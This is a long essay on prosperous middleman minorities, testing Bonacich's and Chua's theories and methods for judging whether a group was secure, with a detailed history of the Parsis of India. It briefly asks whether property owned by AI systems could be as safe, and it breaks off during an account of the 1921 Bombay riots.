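# Prosperous minorities that stayed secure, and whether AI-held wealth could be as safe

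## Why rich minorities are thought to be in danger, and the communities named as exceptions

A middleman minority is an ethnic or religious minority concentrated in trade, lending and brokerage between producers, rulers and consumers. According to Douglas and Saenz's encyclopedia entry *Middleman Minorities*, the sociologist Hubert Blalock coined the term in 1967. The usual examples are the Jews of Europe, the Chinese of Southeast Asia and the Indians of East Africa. Such groups have often grown richer than the people around them, and several have suffered for it. In 1972 Idi Amin confiscated the assets of Uganda's Asians and then expelled them. In 1998 Indonesian mobs looted hundreds of Chinese shops and homes.

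Two American scholars, the sociologist Edna Bonacich and the law professor Amy Chua, built general theories on cases like these. Bonacich's *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (1973) lists "Parsis in India" and "Syrians in West Africa" among the groups that occupy the middleman position. ("Syrians" was then a common name for migrants from what is now Lebanon.) She writes that middleman minorities in general have faced "acute hostility", from boycotts of their livelihood to pogroms and expulsion. Yet the Parsis in India and the Lebanese in West Africa are still there more than fifty years later. Writers who doubt that wealth endangers a minority often add a third case, the Jews of the United States since 1945. How far any of the three is an exception depends on what Bonacich and Chua claim, which is narrower than the popular versions of their theories.

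### Bonacich: from shopkeeping to conflict

Bonacich begins with migrants who do not intend to stay, whom she calls sojourners. They work long hours and spend little because they expect to enjoy their savings in their home country. They also prefer a livelihood they can carry away or sell quickly. Trade and moneylending suit them because a trader's capital turns over fast, while a factory ties it up for years. Tailoring, the independent professions and market gardening with quick crops suit them too. Bonacich finds the word "middleman" something of a misnomer because the common feature of these occupations is liquidity.

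Because sojourners expect to return home, they also stay close to one another. They marry within the group, found their own schools and associations, and mostly stay out of local politics. This solidarity helps them in business, since members lend to each other at low interest, share information, and hire relatives who accept low pay in the hope of having their own shop. In San Francisco in 1909, employees of Japanese-owned laundries worked 60 to 72 hours a week, compared with 49 at white-owned laundries. Guilds and chambers of commerce limit competition within the group.

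Low costs then allow a small group to take over whole lines of trade. In Cambodia in the early 1960s, the Chinese were 7.4 per cent of the population and about 95 per cent of the commercial class. Bonacich also reports that in Stamford, Connecticut, in 1938, Jews were 5 per cent of the population and owned 15 of the 16 men's clothing stores and 13 of the 15 jewellers, but only 23 of the 188 retail groceries.

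The minority then comes into conflict with several groups at once. Customers and tenants resent its prices and rents. Before the Durban riots of 1949, in which Africans attacked Indian homes and shops, many Africans rented plots from Indian landlords and bought food from Indian storekeepers at rising prices. Rival businesses cannot match the minority's low costs. A state report prepared for California's 1919 legislature said that American farmers could not compete with Japanese families who worked in the fields from dawn to dusk. The report was meant to support a stricter law that would force the Japanese off the land. Organised workers fear for their wages. In 1937 a Los Angeles union tried to recruit Japanese grocery clerks because white-owned shops could not afford union wages while their Japanese competitors avoided paying them. The clerks refused, and organised labour picketed the Japanese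 shops. People whose interests otherwise conflict can then unite around the further complaint that the minority is clannish and disloyal and sends the country's money abroad.

Bonacich sees a conflict of real interests behind such hatred. She thinks the common explanation, that a politician or an elite diverts anger onto an innocent scapegoat, is superficial. She says that she means to explain the majority's acts, not justify them. In her account, the acts become so extreme because a rich and well-organised group is hard to dislodge by mild measures, and when those fail, governments try harsher ones. Governments in Southeast Asia, for example, reserved import permits for indigenous businessmen, but many of them sold the permits to Chinese traders who had the capital and contacts to use them. Hostility also drives the minority closer together and strengthens its attachment to a homeland, which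 confirms the majority's suspicions and leads to more hostility.

In her model, the one way out is for members of the group to settle for good, marry outside the group, and take jobs with outsiders as well as employing them, so that they stop being middlemen. She says this had already happened to many individual Jews, Chinese, Indians and Japanese, and might happen to whole communities. She expects a group that stays apart to be defeated in the long run, because it lacks numbers and political power.

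This prediction is hard to test because Bonacich sets no date for "the long run" and says only that the pattern "often" ends in tragedy, so fifty peaceful years do not refute her. Her first premise, that these groups are sojourners who plan to return home, also fits two of the three communities poorly. She concedes that Jewish migrants to the United States had no plan to go back to Eastern Europe, and for both Jews and Parsis she relies on attachment to an ancestral homeland rather than a real intention to return. Douglas and Saenz likewise observe that many middleman groups in the United States have settled or mean to settle. If sojourning drives the cycle, a group that came to stay should meet less hostility, and its survival would be less surprising.

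### Chua: markets, votes and politicians

Chua starts from national policy rather than from the shop and the farm, as Bonacich does. She first set out her theory in 1998, when Western governments and lenders were urging poor countries to adopt free markets and elections together. She argues in *Markets, democracy, and ethnicity* that this combination is dangerous wherever a market-dominant minority lives among a poor majority. A market-dominant minority is an ethnic minority that controls a share of a country's business wealth far above its share of the population. The term applies only if market reforms are likely to preserve or increase the group's dominance, as Chua explains in *Global Capitalism and Nationalist Backlash*. The Russians of Kazakhstan may not meet that condition if they owed their position mainly to tsarist and Soviet favour.

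Chua's standard example is Indonesia, where the Chinese were about 3 per cent of the population and, she says, controlled up to 70 per cent of the private economy. The 70 per cent figure needs some caution because, as Chua notes, hard data are scarce. One study she cites found that ethnic Chinese held 73 per cent of listed equity in 1991, but listed equity is a much narrower category than the private economy.

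The argument is that free markets enrich the minority faster than the majority, whether or not the majority also gains in absolute terms, while elections transfer power to the majority. Politicians then compete for the votes of poor people who see an ethnically distinct group growing rich, so a candidate gains by blaming that group and promising to return the country's wealth to its "true owners". The Wilson Quarterly's *A world on the edge* (2014), an essay adapted from Chua's book *World on Fire*, emphasizes this competition for votes because resentment may stay private without it.

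Fear of the poor majority is much older than the theory. Adam Smith thought that want and envy would drive the poor to invade the possessions of the rich, and James Madison worried about giving full power over property to voters who had none. In the rich democracies, the poor largely did not take the property of the rich. Chua (2000), in *The Paradox of Free Market Democracy*, suggests why, though she calls her answer a hypothesis that she cannot prove. Growth and welfare spending placated the less well-off, constitutions protected property, the vote spread slowly, and many poor people believed that they or their children could rise. She also points to racism, which divided the poor in the United States because many poor whites felt closer to rich whites than to poor blacks. Where the rich are ethnic outsiders, the same kind of feeling unites the poor against them.

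Chua expects at least one of three outcomes, and they can overlap:

- **A backlash against markets.** The state nationalises the minority's firms or reserves trades for others. After the Second World War Thailand closed 27 occupations to the Chinese and Cambodia closed 18.
- **Elimination of the minority,** by forced assimilation, expulsion or killing. Chua cites Uganda's Asians in 1972 and the Tutsi of Rwanda in 1994.
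- **A retreat from democracy.** A ruler shields the minority from the majority and takes a share of its profits, as President Suharto did with Chinese magnates in Indonesia.

The retreat from democracy matters for any list of exceptions because it keeps the minority safe, at least for as long as the ruler lasts. Chua's own example involves one of the three communities, the Lebanese. In Prospect's *Vengeful majorities* (2003), she describes how Siaka Stevens, who made himself dictator of Sierra Leone in the early 1970s, allied himself with five Lebanese diamond dealers and protected the Lebanese in return for a cut. Her theory predicts decades without a pogrom under such a bargain, so a minority would count against it only if its security survived the loss of its patron or existed without one.

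Chua's theory also applies only to countries with widespread poverty and a market-dominant minority, and by her account the United States has neither. In her 1999 lecture *Markets, Democracy, and Ethnic Conflict*, she says that neither Koreans nor Jews control 70 per cent of the American private economy. According to her Prospect essay, India has no market-dominant minority at the national level, though it has plenty in individual states. Her Indian examples elsewhere are south Indians in Bombay and Bengalis in Assam. She does not mention the Parsis, although Bombay is their main home. Of the three supposed exceptions, only the Lebanese plainly fall under her theory. The safety of American Jews is therefore no evidence against it, and that of the Parsis is at most weak evidence.

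Critics also dispute how well the theory explains the cases it is meant to cover. In *Democracy, Markets and Doomsaying*, a review of *World on Fire*, Ginsburg objects that Chua collects anecdotes and defines her terms so loosely that almost any ethnic conflict fits. He says she treats the Rwandan genocide as a product of democracy because most of the population supported it, even though Rwanda in 1993 was hardly a democracy. His counterexample is Thailand, which has a market-dominant Chinese minority and adopted a new constitution in 1997 along with economic reforms. No backlash followed, and the distinction between Thai and Sino-Thai nearly disappeared. Chua could reply that the Thai state had earlier forced the Chinese to assimilate, and she has always denied offering a universal law. Ginsburg also cites statistical work on ethnic violence, which raises separate questions about how to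 count cases. His remark that people seldom study the ethnic conflicts that did not occur applies to both theories.

### The three communities and the explanations for their security

People have long compared Jews, Parsis and Lebanese. According to an essay published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, the Parsis have been called "the Jews of India" and the Lebanese "the Jews of West Africa".

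The Parsis descend from Zoroastrians who left Iran for western India after the Arab conquest of Persia. They number well under a hundred thousand in a country of more than a billion, and most live in Mumbai or Gujarat. They became known for shipbuilding, the cotton and China trades, banking and heavy industry.

American Jews descend mostly from Central and Eastern European migrants. Estimates of their number range from about six to eight million, depending on who is counted as Jewish, or roughly 2 per cent of the US population. Many of the early generations worked in the clothing trade and shops, and their descendants more often work in the professions and larger businesses.

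The Lebanese of West Africa began arriving in the late nineteenth century, many of them very poor, and settled in towns from Senegal to Nigeria. Estimates of their number in the region are unreliable, ranging from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. They went into retail and importing, and in Sierra Leone also into diamonds.

Four explanations for their security recur. The rule of law, meaning government bound by public, general rules that independent courts apply equally to everyone, may stop a majority from taking the minority's wealth. Economic growth may give the majority less reason to want that wealth, since people with rising incomes have more to lose from upheaval. Political integration, meaning equal citizenship and a share in voting, parties and public office, may give the minority allies and a say in decisions that affect it. Small size may keep a group from alarming anyone.

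The theories support some of these explanations more than others. Chua's account of the rich democracies supports the explanations based on the rule of law and growth. The one way out that Bonacich describes resembles integration, although she has marriage and employment in mind more than public office. She also counts a lack of numbers among the reasons why middleman minorities lose, which contradicts the explanation based on small size.

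A rival explanation is that the minority does work the majority wants and cannot easily replace. Indonesia provides a partial test. After Suharto fell in 1998, the new government cancelled rice-distribution contracts with hundreds of Chinese traders and gave them to newcomers, many with little experience. Distribution broke down, and according to Chua, officials were soon secretly subcontracting the work back to the Chinese. The traders' skills won back some of the business but had not prevented the cancellations or the riots that preceded them.

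The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which some writers propose should be able to own property. Critics dispute whether people, or other AI systems, would leave that property alone. Anyone who cites the Parsis or American Jews as a reassuring precedent needs to know what kept those communities safe and whether it could also protect an AI owner.

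## How to decide whether a community was prosperous and secure

Before asking what kept a community safe, a researcher has to establish that it was richer than its neighbours and that it was safe. A researcher who judges a whole community's wealth by a few famous industrialists, or who starts the record just after a riot, can make almost any minority look prosperous and secure. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the measure of prosperity, a single scale for every kind of harm, and the dates and borders before looking at what happened.

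### Measuring prosperity

A community is prosperous if its income per head, wealth per head, or share of business ownership is well above the national average. The same community can be prosperous by one of these measures and not by another.

Income best reflects how ordinary members live, but measuring it requires a survey or census that asks about ethnicity or religion. The United States census does not ask about religion. National samples also often include too few members of a small group to estimate their income. A random sample of 10,000 Indians would on average contain fewer than one Parsi, so any figure for Parsi incomes has to come from a special survey or an enormous one.

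Wealth is closer to what the theories are about, because a majority might seize property. But few governments measure wealth by ethnic group, and owners who fear seizure have good reason to hide it or move it abroad. Averages can also mislead. Suppose a community of 10,000 people has ten magnates with $100 million each, while everyone else owns $5,000, in a country where average wealth is $10,000. The community's average is about $105,000, more than ten times the national average, although all but ten of its members own half the national average. The median, the wealth of the person in the middle of the ranking, is $5,000.

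Chua's term "market-dominant minority" is based on business ownership, which surveys of firms can measure. *Why Are There So Few Black-Owned Firms in Africa?* uses such surveys from five sub-Saharan countries and reports that minority-owned firms often dominate private business outside the extractive industries. Black-owned firms there start smaller and grow more slowly. These figures cover only the formal private sector, so they leave out street traders and unregistered workshops. They also leave out members of the minority who own no firm.

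One way round these problems is to combine several indicators. The Minorities at Risk project, a dataset at the University of Maryland, scores each group's economic position against the majority's on income, property, higher education, and presence in commerce, the professions and official posts. But it only covers groups that have at least 100,000 members or make up at least 1 per cent of the country's population, according to *World on Fire?* (Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin, 2007). The Parsis of India meet neither condition.

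No single measure therefore works for every community. It is sensible to use the median income or wealth of members if available, then the average, then business ownership. Where only business ownership is known, the evidence shows that the community has a rich business class, but not that the community as a whole is rich.

### Grading harm in five steps

"Secure" also needs a scale, since few minorities anywhere have met no hostility at all. The one below has five steps:

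1. Social exclusion. Private people insult or boycott members of the group, or refuse to hire them, rent to them or admit them to clubs.
2. Legal exclusion. The state bars the group from citizenship, land, public office or certain trades. Indigenisation laws, which reserve trades or company shares for citizens or for people of local descent, belong here unless they force owners to give up what they already have.
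3. Isolated violence. Attackers kill, injure or rob individuals, or damage single buildings, and the attacks do not spread.
4. Mass violence or targeted seizure. Crowds, militias or soldiers attack the group across a town or a country, or the state takes its property, or lets others take it, without full compensation.
5. Expulsion. The government removes the group from the country and does not let it return.

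A community was secure over a stated period if it suffered no mass violence, targeted seizure or expulsion. Lesser harms still belong in the record, but they do not make a community insecure. American Jews, for example, could be excluded from clubs and occasionally murdered and still count as secure. This is a low standard, and a stricter one might count a community as insecure after the murder of a single worshipper.

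The order of the five steps reflects how secure the group's place in the country is, not how much the group suffers. Genocide counts as mass violence, though it is far worse than any expulsion. Garrity (2022), in *Introducing the Government-Sponsored Mass Expulsion Dataset*, distinguishes these policies by aim: expulsion removes a group, genocide annihilates it, massacre controls it, and coercive assimilation destroys its culture. Coercive assimilation fits the five steps poorly. Bans on a minority's schools or names are best treated as legal exclusion, with a note that a group may escape later attacks because it has become harder to recognise.

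The *Religious Minorities at Risk (RMAR) Codebook* (2023), from Bar-Ilan University and GIGA, provides a precedent for distinguishing social from legal exclusion. It describes a dataset of 771 religious minorities in some 183 countries, which records discrimination by governments and by society separately. This is useful because the remedies differ, since a court can strike down a discriminatory law but has much less power over whom people befriend or buy from.

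Some cases are hard to grade, such as a general nationalisation that also takes the minority's firms. If the state takes every bank, including the minority's, the seizure is not targeted. But a law with neutral wording can still be aimed at the minority, and the evidence for that is who lost property, who received it and what officials said at the time.

The other difficulty is that a government can drive people out without ordering them to leave. Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Do Mass Expulsions Still Happen?* describes governments that destroy homes, seize assets and kill some members of a group so that the rest will flee. That counts as expulsion. If many families leave because new licensing rules have ruined their trade, the harm is legal exclusion, but the record should include how many left. Otherwise a count of attacks on those who remain will make the community look more secure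 than it was.

### Choosing the period and the place

Whether a community appears secure can depend on the years examined, as the history of Uganda's Asians shows. In 1972 Idi Amin gave them 90 days to leave. According to Good Authority (2022), a political science website, he expelled more than 50,000 people, nearly 20,000 of them Ugandan citizens, and about 1,500 remained at the deadline. In 1986 President Yoweri Museveni invited them back, and Uganda has a vibrant Asian community today. A record that began in 1986 rather than at independence in 1962 would omit the expulsion.

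The writer should therefore start the period at an event chosen for reasons other than its effect on the answer, such as a country's independence or a new constitution. That suggests 1947 for the Parsis of India and, for the Lebanese in West Africa, the year each state became independent, mostly between 1957 and 1965. The usual starting date for American Jews, 1945, is harder to justify because the people who chose it already knew that the following decades had gone well. A writer who uses it should at least briefly compare their record after 1945 with the decades before.

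The verdict on a community can also depend on which countries the writer includes. Asians in East Africa, for example, stayed in Kenya but lost everything in Uganda. Claims about the Lebanese often refer to "parts of" West Africa. If those parts are just the countries where nothing terrible happened, the claim is true by definition. A fair test includes every country in the region where the Lebanese had a substantial business presence.

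### Survivorship bias and the missing cases

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from cases that lasted while leaving out similar cases that did not. For example, economists used to estimate the long-run return on shares mainly from American data. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected price indexes for 39 markets and found that American shares had gained 4.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, the highest of all. The median for the other countries was 0.8 per cent, so an investor who studied only the United States would have thought the highest return was normal. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, lists expropriation, political upheaval and war among the troubles that frequently struck the world's markets.

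The same error is common in political research. As Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), a study of only countries with a certain outcome cannot show what caused it, because the supposed cause may be just as common where the outcome did not occur. When she tested the arguments of three respected studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, the conclusions changed in all three.

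Even a complete list of today's cases may not solve the problem. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Waldner and Smith note that datasets of "all countries" omit states that disappeared, which distorts results if the cause under study affected which states survived. Likewise, a list of rich minorities drawn up now omits those that governments destroyed or drove out. The list has to start from the communities that existed at the beginning of the period studied.

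The table below gives a few other candidates, with outcomes only.

| Community | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jains in India | Since 1947 | Stayed |
| Swedish speakers in Finland | Since 1917 | Stayed; Swedish is still a national language |
| Chinese in Thailand | Since 1945 | Stayed, despite legal exclusion from many trades |
| Asians in Kenya | Since 1963 | Stayed in reduced numbers; looters attacked Asian shops in Nairobi in 1982 |
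| Chinese in Indonesia | Since 1945 | Most stayed; mass violence in 1998 |
| Asians in Uganda | Since 1962 | Expulsion in 1972; some returned later |
| Indians in Burma | Since 1948 | Hundreds of thousands left after the state took over private businesses in the 1960s |
| Greeks in Istanbul | Since 1923 | Mass violence in 1955, expulsions in 1964; very few remain |
| Jews in Germany | 1871–1945 | Legal exclusion, seizure and genocide after 1933 |

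A community can stay in a country without being secure, as the Indonesian and Kenyan rows show. Some of the candidates may also not count as prosperous. Finland's Swedish speakers once supplied much of the country's elite, but they also included many farmers and fishermen.

These nine rows are also hand-picked, so a success rate calculated from them would not be reliable, but they are useful for testing explanations. If a feature of the Parsis or of American Jews was equally present among the Greeks of Istanbul or the Jews of Germany, that feature alone cannot explain why one group stayed secure and another did not.

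A list of only disasters misleads in the opposite direction. Garrity counted 139 mass expulsions between 1900 and 2020. In an article for Good Authority, she attributes 46 per cent of them to regimes that mixed democratic and authoritarian features, 37 per cent to authoritarian regimes and 17 per cent to democracies. The democracies include the United States, which in the 1930s and again in the 1950s expelled Mexicans together with Mexican Americans who held US citizenship. These percentages don't show which kind of regime was most dangerous, because they don't account for how many countries had each kind of government, or for how long.

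### What eighty quiet years can prove

A long peaceful record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a community runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year, and that each year is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and its chance of getting through eighty is 0.99 multiplied by itself eighty times:

0.99^80 ≈ 0.45

So a community in real danger, with a 1 per cent risk each year, still has a 45 per cent chance of eighty quiet years. The 1 per cent is illustrative but not absurd. Good Authority gives an average of 1.56 mass expulsions a year over the past half-century, which across roughly 190 countries comes to about 0.8 per cent per country per year. The risk to any one minority is lower, because most countries contain several, but the count leaves out massacres and seizures without expulsion.

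One can also reason backwards, from the quiet record to the risk. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. If *n* independent trials produce no bad event, the highest risk still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

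1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a community has gone eighty years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its annual risk is 3.7 per cent. At that level of risk it would have only a 5 per cent chance of eighty quiet years, and at any higher level the chance would be smaller. But 3.7 per cent a year is an enormous risk, equivalent to a catastrophe every 27 years on average. A community would need 299 quiet years to bring the upper bound below 1 per cent. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from a few trouble-free patients that a treatment is harmless, and the same caution applies to a few trouble-free decades.

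Assuming that years are independent makes the record look more informative than it is, because danger tends to come with particular events, such as a coup, a slump or the fall of a protector. Suppose that a minority is at risk only when a ruler who protects it loses power, and that this happened twice in eighty years. The community has then passed two tests rather than eighty, and with *n* = 2 the formula gives an upper bound of 78 per cent for the risk at the next change of ruler.

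At a risk of 3 per cent a year, a single community has about a 9 per cent chance of eighty quiet years. The chance that three named communities all have eighty quiet years is 0.087 × 0.087 × 0.087, or less than one in a thousand. Combining communities in this way can seem to show that the true risk is well below 3 per cent.

That would follow if the three had been drawn at random or named in advance, but writers picked the Parsis, American Jews and the Lebanese because they already knew how those communities had fared. If thirty rich minorities each faced a 3 per cent risk every year, on average 2.6 of them would have eighty quiet years by luck alone, and the chance of finding at least three would be about even. Thirty is a modest number, since Chua names market-dominant minorities in 53 countries. People who went looking for exceptions could therefore expect to find roughly three even in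 a very dangerous world.

### A cross-country test of Chua's theory

It is better to compare many countries, including those where things went badly. The economists Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin tested Chua's claim that markets and democracy together produce ethnic violence where a minority dominates business this way, using data on 107 countries from 1984 to 2003.

Their main list of market-dominant minorities came from the Minorities at Risk dataset. They counted a country as having one if at least one minority was economically better off than the majority. That gave 37 countries with such a minority and 118 without, although some lacked enough data for the analysis. As a check, they compiled a second list from Chua's book, with 53 countries that had such a minority and 45 that did not. Of the 98 countries on both lists, 66 had the same classification in each.

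No source recorded ethnic violence directly, so the economists built a substitute from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service that rates countries for investors. They multiplied its score for ethnic tensions by its score for internal conflict, which covers civil war, terrorism, civil disorder and the threat of a coup. The result runs from −72 for the calmest countries to 0 for the worst. They measured democracy on a scale from −10 to +10, and globalisation with an index of economic, political and social openness.

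In simplified form, their equation is:

violence = country effect + year effect + *b*₁G + *b*₂D + *b*₃MG + *b*₄MD + *b*₅DG + *b*₆MDG + other factors

G stands for globalisation and D for democracy. M is 1 if the country has a market-dominant minority and 0 otherwise. The test can show whether violence rises more in countries with such a minority when they become more democratic or more globalised. It cannot show whether those countries are more violent in general, because the country effect absorbs everything about a country that stays constant, including whether it has such a minority.

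Chua's theory predicts that democracy should increase violence in countries with a market-dominant minority, and more so as globalisation advances. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin found no such effect across their whole sample. In countries with a market-dominant minority, neither democracy nor globalisation had a statistically significant relation to violence. In countries without one, democracy was associated with more violence once globalisation was fairly high. In their preferred estimate, the effect of one extra point of democracy on violence in those countries is −1.58 + 0.92G, where G is the globalisation score. This turns positive at a score of about 1.7, just below the sample average of 1.85. They conclude that market-dominant minorities are neither necessary nor sufficient for the violence Chua describes.

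The size of these effects is uncertain. For countries with a market-dominant minority, the published coefficients add up to an effect of 0.7 to 1.0 for each point of democracy, but the axis of the accompanying graph stops at 0.3. The finding of no effect did hold in many other checks, including those that used different measures of democracy and violence or excluded the rich OECD countries.

In Sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, democracy increased violence in countries with a market-dominant minority, and the effect grew with globalisation, as Chua would expect. In African countries without such a minority, democracy reduced violence. The economists left the reason for the contrast to later research. The published version, *Democracy, globalization and ethnic violence* (Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin, 2013), covers the same years and also finds support for Chua's thesis in Sub-Saharan Africa but none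 worldwide.

The unfavorable African result does not cover the Lebanese, because the main list does not include them. Chua's list names the Lebanese in fourteen West African countries, but Minorities at Risk names them in none. It lists eight of those countries, including Sierra Leone and Senegal, as having no market-dominant minority. Its African entries are mostly groups such as the Tutsi of Rwanda and Burundi, the Ibo of Nigeria and the Europeans of South Africa, several of which had held or fought for political power. It includes Kenya because of the Kalenjin, and Uganda because of the Ankole and Baganda. It does not include Uganda's Asians, whom Amin had driven out twelve years before the study period began. Both Chua and the main list classify India and the United States as having no market-dominant minority.

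The outcome variable is also limited because it rates the whole country and does not identify the victims. A civil war between two poor groups raises the score even if nobody harms the rich minority, while a quiet confiscation of the minority's shops might not change it. The study therefore tests Chua's claim about where violence breaks out, but it provides little evidence about how safe rich minorities are.

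Cederman, Gleditsch and Hug (2013) later found in *Elections and Ethnic Civil War* that ethnic civil wars are more likely after competitive elections. This supports Chua's suspicion of early voting but does not concern rich minorities in particular. Garrity's dissertation, *Disorderly And Inhumane* (2022), is closer to the question. It examines why governments expel ethnic groups, some of them as supposed economic threats, by comparing four pairs of governments. Both governments in each pair had similar motives for expulsion, but only one went ahead. They differed mainly in alliances, the attitude of the group's homeland and pressure from other countries. All three factors are external, whereas the usual explanations for the security of the Parsis, American Jews and the Lebanese concern conditions inside the country where they live.

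## The Parsis of India

Crowds attacked the Parsis of Bombay in 1851, 1874 and 1921, and all three attacks count as mass violence on the five-step scale. Nothing comparable has happened to the Parsis in India since independence in 1947. People who cite them as a secure rich minority often say, wrongly, that their neighbours have left them in peace ever since a Hindu king let them settle in Gujarat as refugees from Iran. The story of their arrival depends on a single poem.

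### From Gujarat to the Bombay mills

The *Qissa-i Sanjan* (Story of Sanjan) is a poem that an elderly priest, Bahman Kaikobad, completed in Gujarat in about 1600. According to Williams, in *The Literary Re-placement of ‘Iran’ in India*, he drew on oral tradition about a migration some eight centuries earlier. He gave no dates for the migration, only intervals such as "fifteen years". Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Parsi Communities i. Early History* gives scholars' estimates ranging from 716 to 936. In the poem, a local ruler admits the refugees on condition that they explain their religion, give up their weapons and adopt the local language and women's dress. No independent source confirms this agreement. The poem also describes a later war in which the Parsis fought for Sanjan's Hindu ruler against a Muslim army, which took the town.

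Firmer evidence begins in the early eleventh century, when Zoroastrian visitors carved their names in the Kanheri caves near Bombay. The carvings show that Zoroastrians were on the coast, but not how other people treated them. The Parsis became rich much later, through trade with Europeans, so these early centuries provide little evidence about the safety of rich minorities.

The first Zoroastrian known to have lived in Bombay, Dorabji Nanabhoy, arrived in about 1640. He handled the Portuguese rulers' trade with local people and later collected taxes for the British, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica. Other Parsis served as soldiers. In 1692 Rustomjee Dorabjee raised a militia, mostly of Koli fishermen, to help the English defend the island, and they rewarded him with a hereditary title, according to Simin Patel's 2015 doctoral dissertation on the Parsis of colonial Bombay. In 1735 the East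 India Company granted land in Bombay to a master shipbuilder, Lowjee Nusserwanji, whose family took the name of his trade, Wadia. By 1780 Parsis made up 9.2 per cent of the town, according to *The Parsis*, a page from TIFR, a research institute in Mumbai. More Parsis moved to Bombay after a famine in Gujarat in 1790 and a fire in Surat in 1837.

Many of the great Parsi fortunes came from the China trade. Merchants shipped raw cotton and opium from Bombay to Canton, although China had banned opium and it had to be smuggled in. Artha Vijnana's *The story of Parsis*, a student article, quotes the researcher Kejia Yan, who finds that almost all the leading Parsi families took part. The article attributes their success to the East India Company having less control over the trade in Bombay than in Calcutta. The best known of these merchants was Jamsetjee Jejeebhoy, whom the British made a baronet.

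Parsis then put their capital into industry. Cowasji Davar founded Bombay's first cotton mill in the 1850s. Jamsetji Tata opened a mill in Nagpur in 1877, and his sons later founded India's first large steelworks. The Wadias also went into textiles, and Ardeshir Godrej made locks and safes.

The earlier part of this history matches Bonacich's account of middlemen, since the Parsis worked as brokers, tax collectors and traders between rulers and the population. Her account doesn't fit the later part, because a steelworks is hard to sell or move, unlike the liquid capital she described. The families who built mills and shipyards also evidently meant to stay.

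### Rich families and poor ones

The evidence for Parsi wealth today is mostly a list of famous names. Artha Vijnana's article lists four Parsis among India's twenty richest people but gives no date. It also puts the Parsis at 0.06 per cent of the population, more than ten times their share in the census, so its figures need checking. Parsis are clearly heavily over-represented among the owners of large Indian companies. However, philanthropic trusts own about two thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group, which is the fortune most closely associated with Parsis. Most of what the trusts give goes to people who are not Parsis.

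The wealth of Parsis below the magnates is less clear. Live History India's *Who are the Parsis?* describes a community already divided in the late eighteenth century between rich merchants and a majority who lived in tenements with shared toilets. In 2009 the Tata Institute of Social Sciences studied poorer Parsis and found growing hardship, including some families below the official poverty line. The Free Press Journal reported these findings in 2026 from a talk by Dinshaw Tamboly, who blamed unemployment, ill health and the large number of elderly dependants. Tamboly chairs a charity that helps poor Zoroastrians, so he has reason to stress the problem. Because the study looked at poorer Parsis, it also cannot show how many Parsis are poor.

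The 2001 census, however, recorded about 98 per cent literacy among Parsis, compared with 65 per cent for India as a whole. The typical Parsi therefore probably earns more than the typical Indian, though literacy rates do not show how much more. By the standard set earlier, the Parsis are prosperous in business ownership and probably in income.

### The riots of 1832, 1851 and 1874

In 1832 Parsis rioted against the government. Lists of Parsi riots often begin with this one, but it was not an attack on the minority. The British were killing stray dogs, which Zoroastrians revere, and the dog-catchers had entered Parsi houses. On 7 June Parsis closed the shops, stopped bread from reaching the soldiers and threw a dead goose into the Chief Justice's carriage. In an account reprinted in the Indian magazine Frontline (2013), the nineteenth-century writer Govind Narayan says that most of the rioters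 were cooks, water-carriers and other poor Parsis, that the rich stayed out, and that nobody died. The historian Jesse Palsetia argues in *Mad Dogs and Parsis* that the strike showed how far Parsi commercial power could disrupt the city.

The attack of 1851 began over a portrait of the Prophet Muhammad. A Gujarati magazine with a Parsi editor had printed it with a profile of him, and a flaw in the portrait made him look blind in one eye. On 17 October somebody pasted the page on the wall of Bombay's main mosque. Muslim crowds beat Parsi carriage drivers, looted liquor shops and sacked fire temples for about a month, according to Scroll.in, an Indian news site. Simin Patel counts one death and fewer than twenty severe injuries.

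The government called in the army. On 24 November the editor told a meeting of both communities that he had intended no offence. Jejeebhoy, the city's chief Muslim judge and other leaders then rode through the Muslim districts, with Parsis and Muslims sharing carriages.

In 1874 a riot broke out over a book by Rustomjee Jalbhoy, a Parsi who had compiled lives of the prophets from Western authors. Muslims found his account of Muhammad insulting. The police commissioner, Frank Souter, took copies from the author and thought this had settled the matter. On 11 February eight Parsis went to the police to warn of an attack, and the deputy commissioner assured them that a meeting of Muslim leaders would ease the tension. Two days later, after Friday prayers, crowds broke into Parsi houses and put out the sacred fires in two temples.

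On the Saturday, a Parsi delegation asked the governor, Sir Philip Wodehouse, for troops, but he refused. Souter called out the military only after Parsis and Muslims fought beside a Muslim burial ground on the Sunday. Simin Patel puts the toll at seven dead, more than 50 seriously injured and about 32,000 rupees' worth of property destroyed or stolen. The victims included Muslims whom Parsis had attacked, and one of the dead was an eighty-year-old Muslim carpenter.

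Wodehouse advised the Parsis to defend themselves and not to depend entirely on the government. They did not form the volunteer force he suggested. Instead, more than 8,000 of them signed a memorial to the Secretary of State in London. According to Hansard, he had not yet replied in June. Attempts at formal reconciliation in Bombay broke down when the Muslim leaders did not supply an authenticated copy of their resolution of regret. The Parsis were on good terms with their rulers but had found that those rulers could be slow to protect them.

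The riots of 1851 and 1874 did not arise from economic grievances, although looters profited from both. Both riots are therefore weak evidence for the theories of Bonacich and Chua, which the next riot fits better.

### The Prince of Wales Riots of 1921

In 1921 Mohandas Gandhi was leading a mass movement to boycott British courts, schools and goods. Most Parsis distrusted it. Dinyar Patel (2018), in *Beyond Hindu–Muslim unity*, finds several reasons. Many were loyal to the British or preferred constitutional methods. Many also worked in law, finance and government or owned liquor shops, which Gandhi wanted to close. They also feared that an alliance of Hindus and Muslims would leave no place for a community of about 100,000. In June Gandhi tried to reassure their leaders by telling them he had never heard of a Hindu–Parsi riot.

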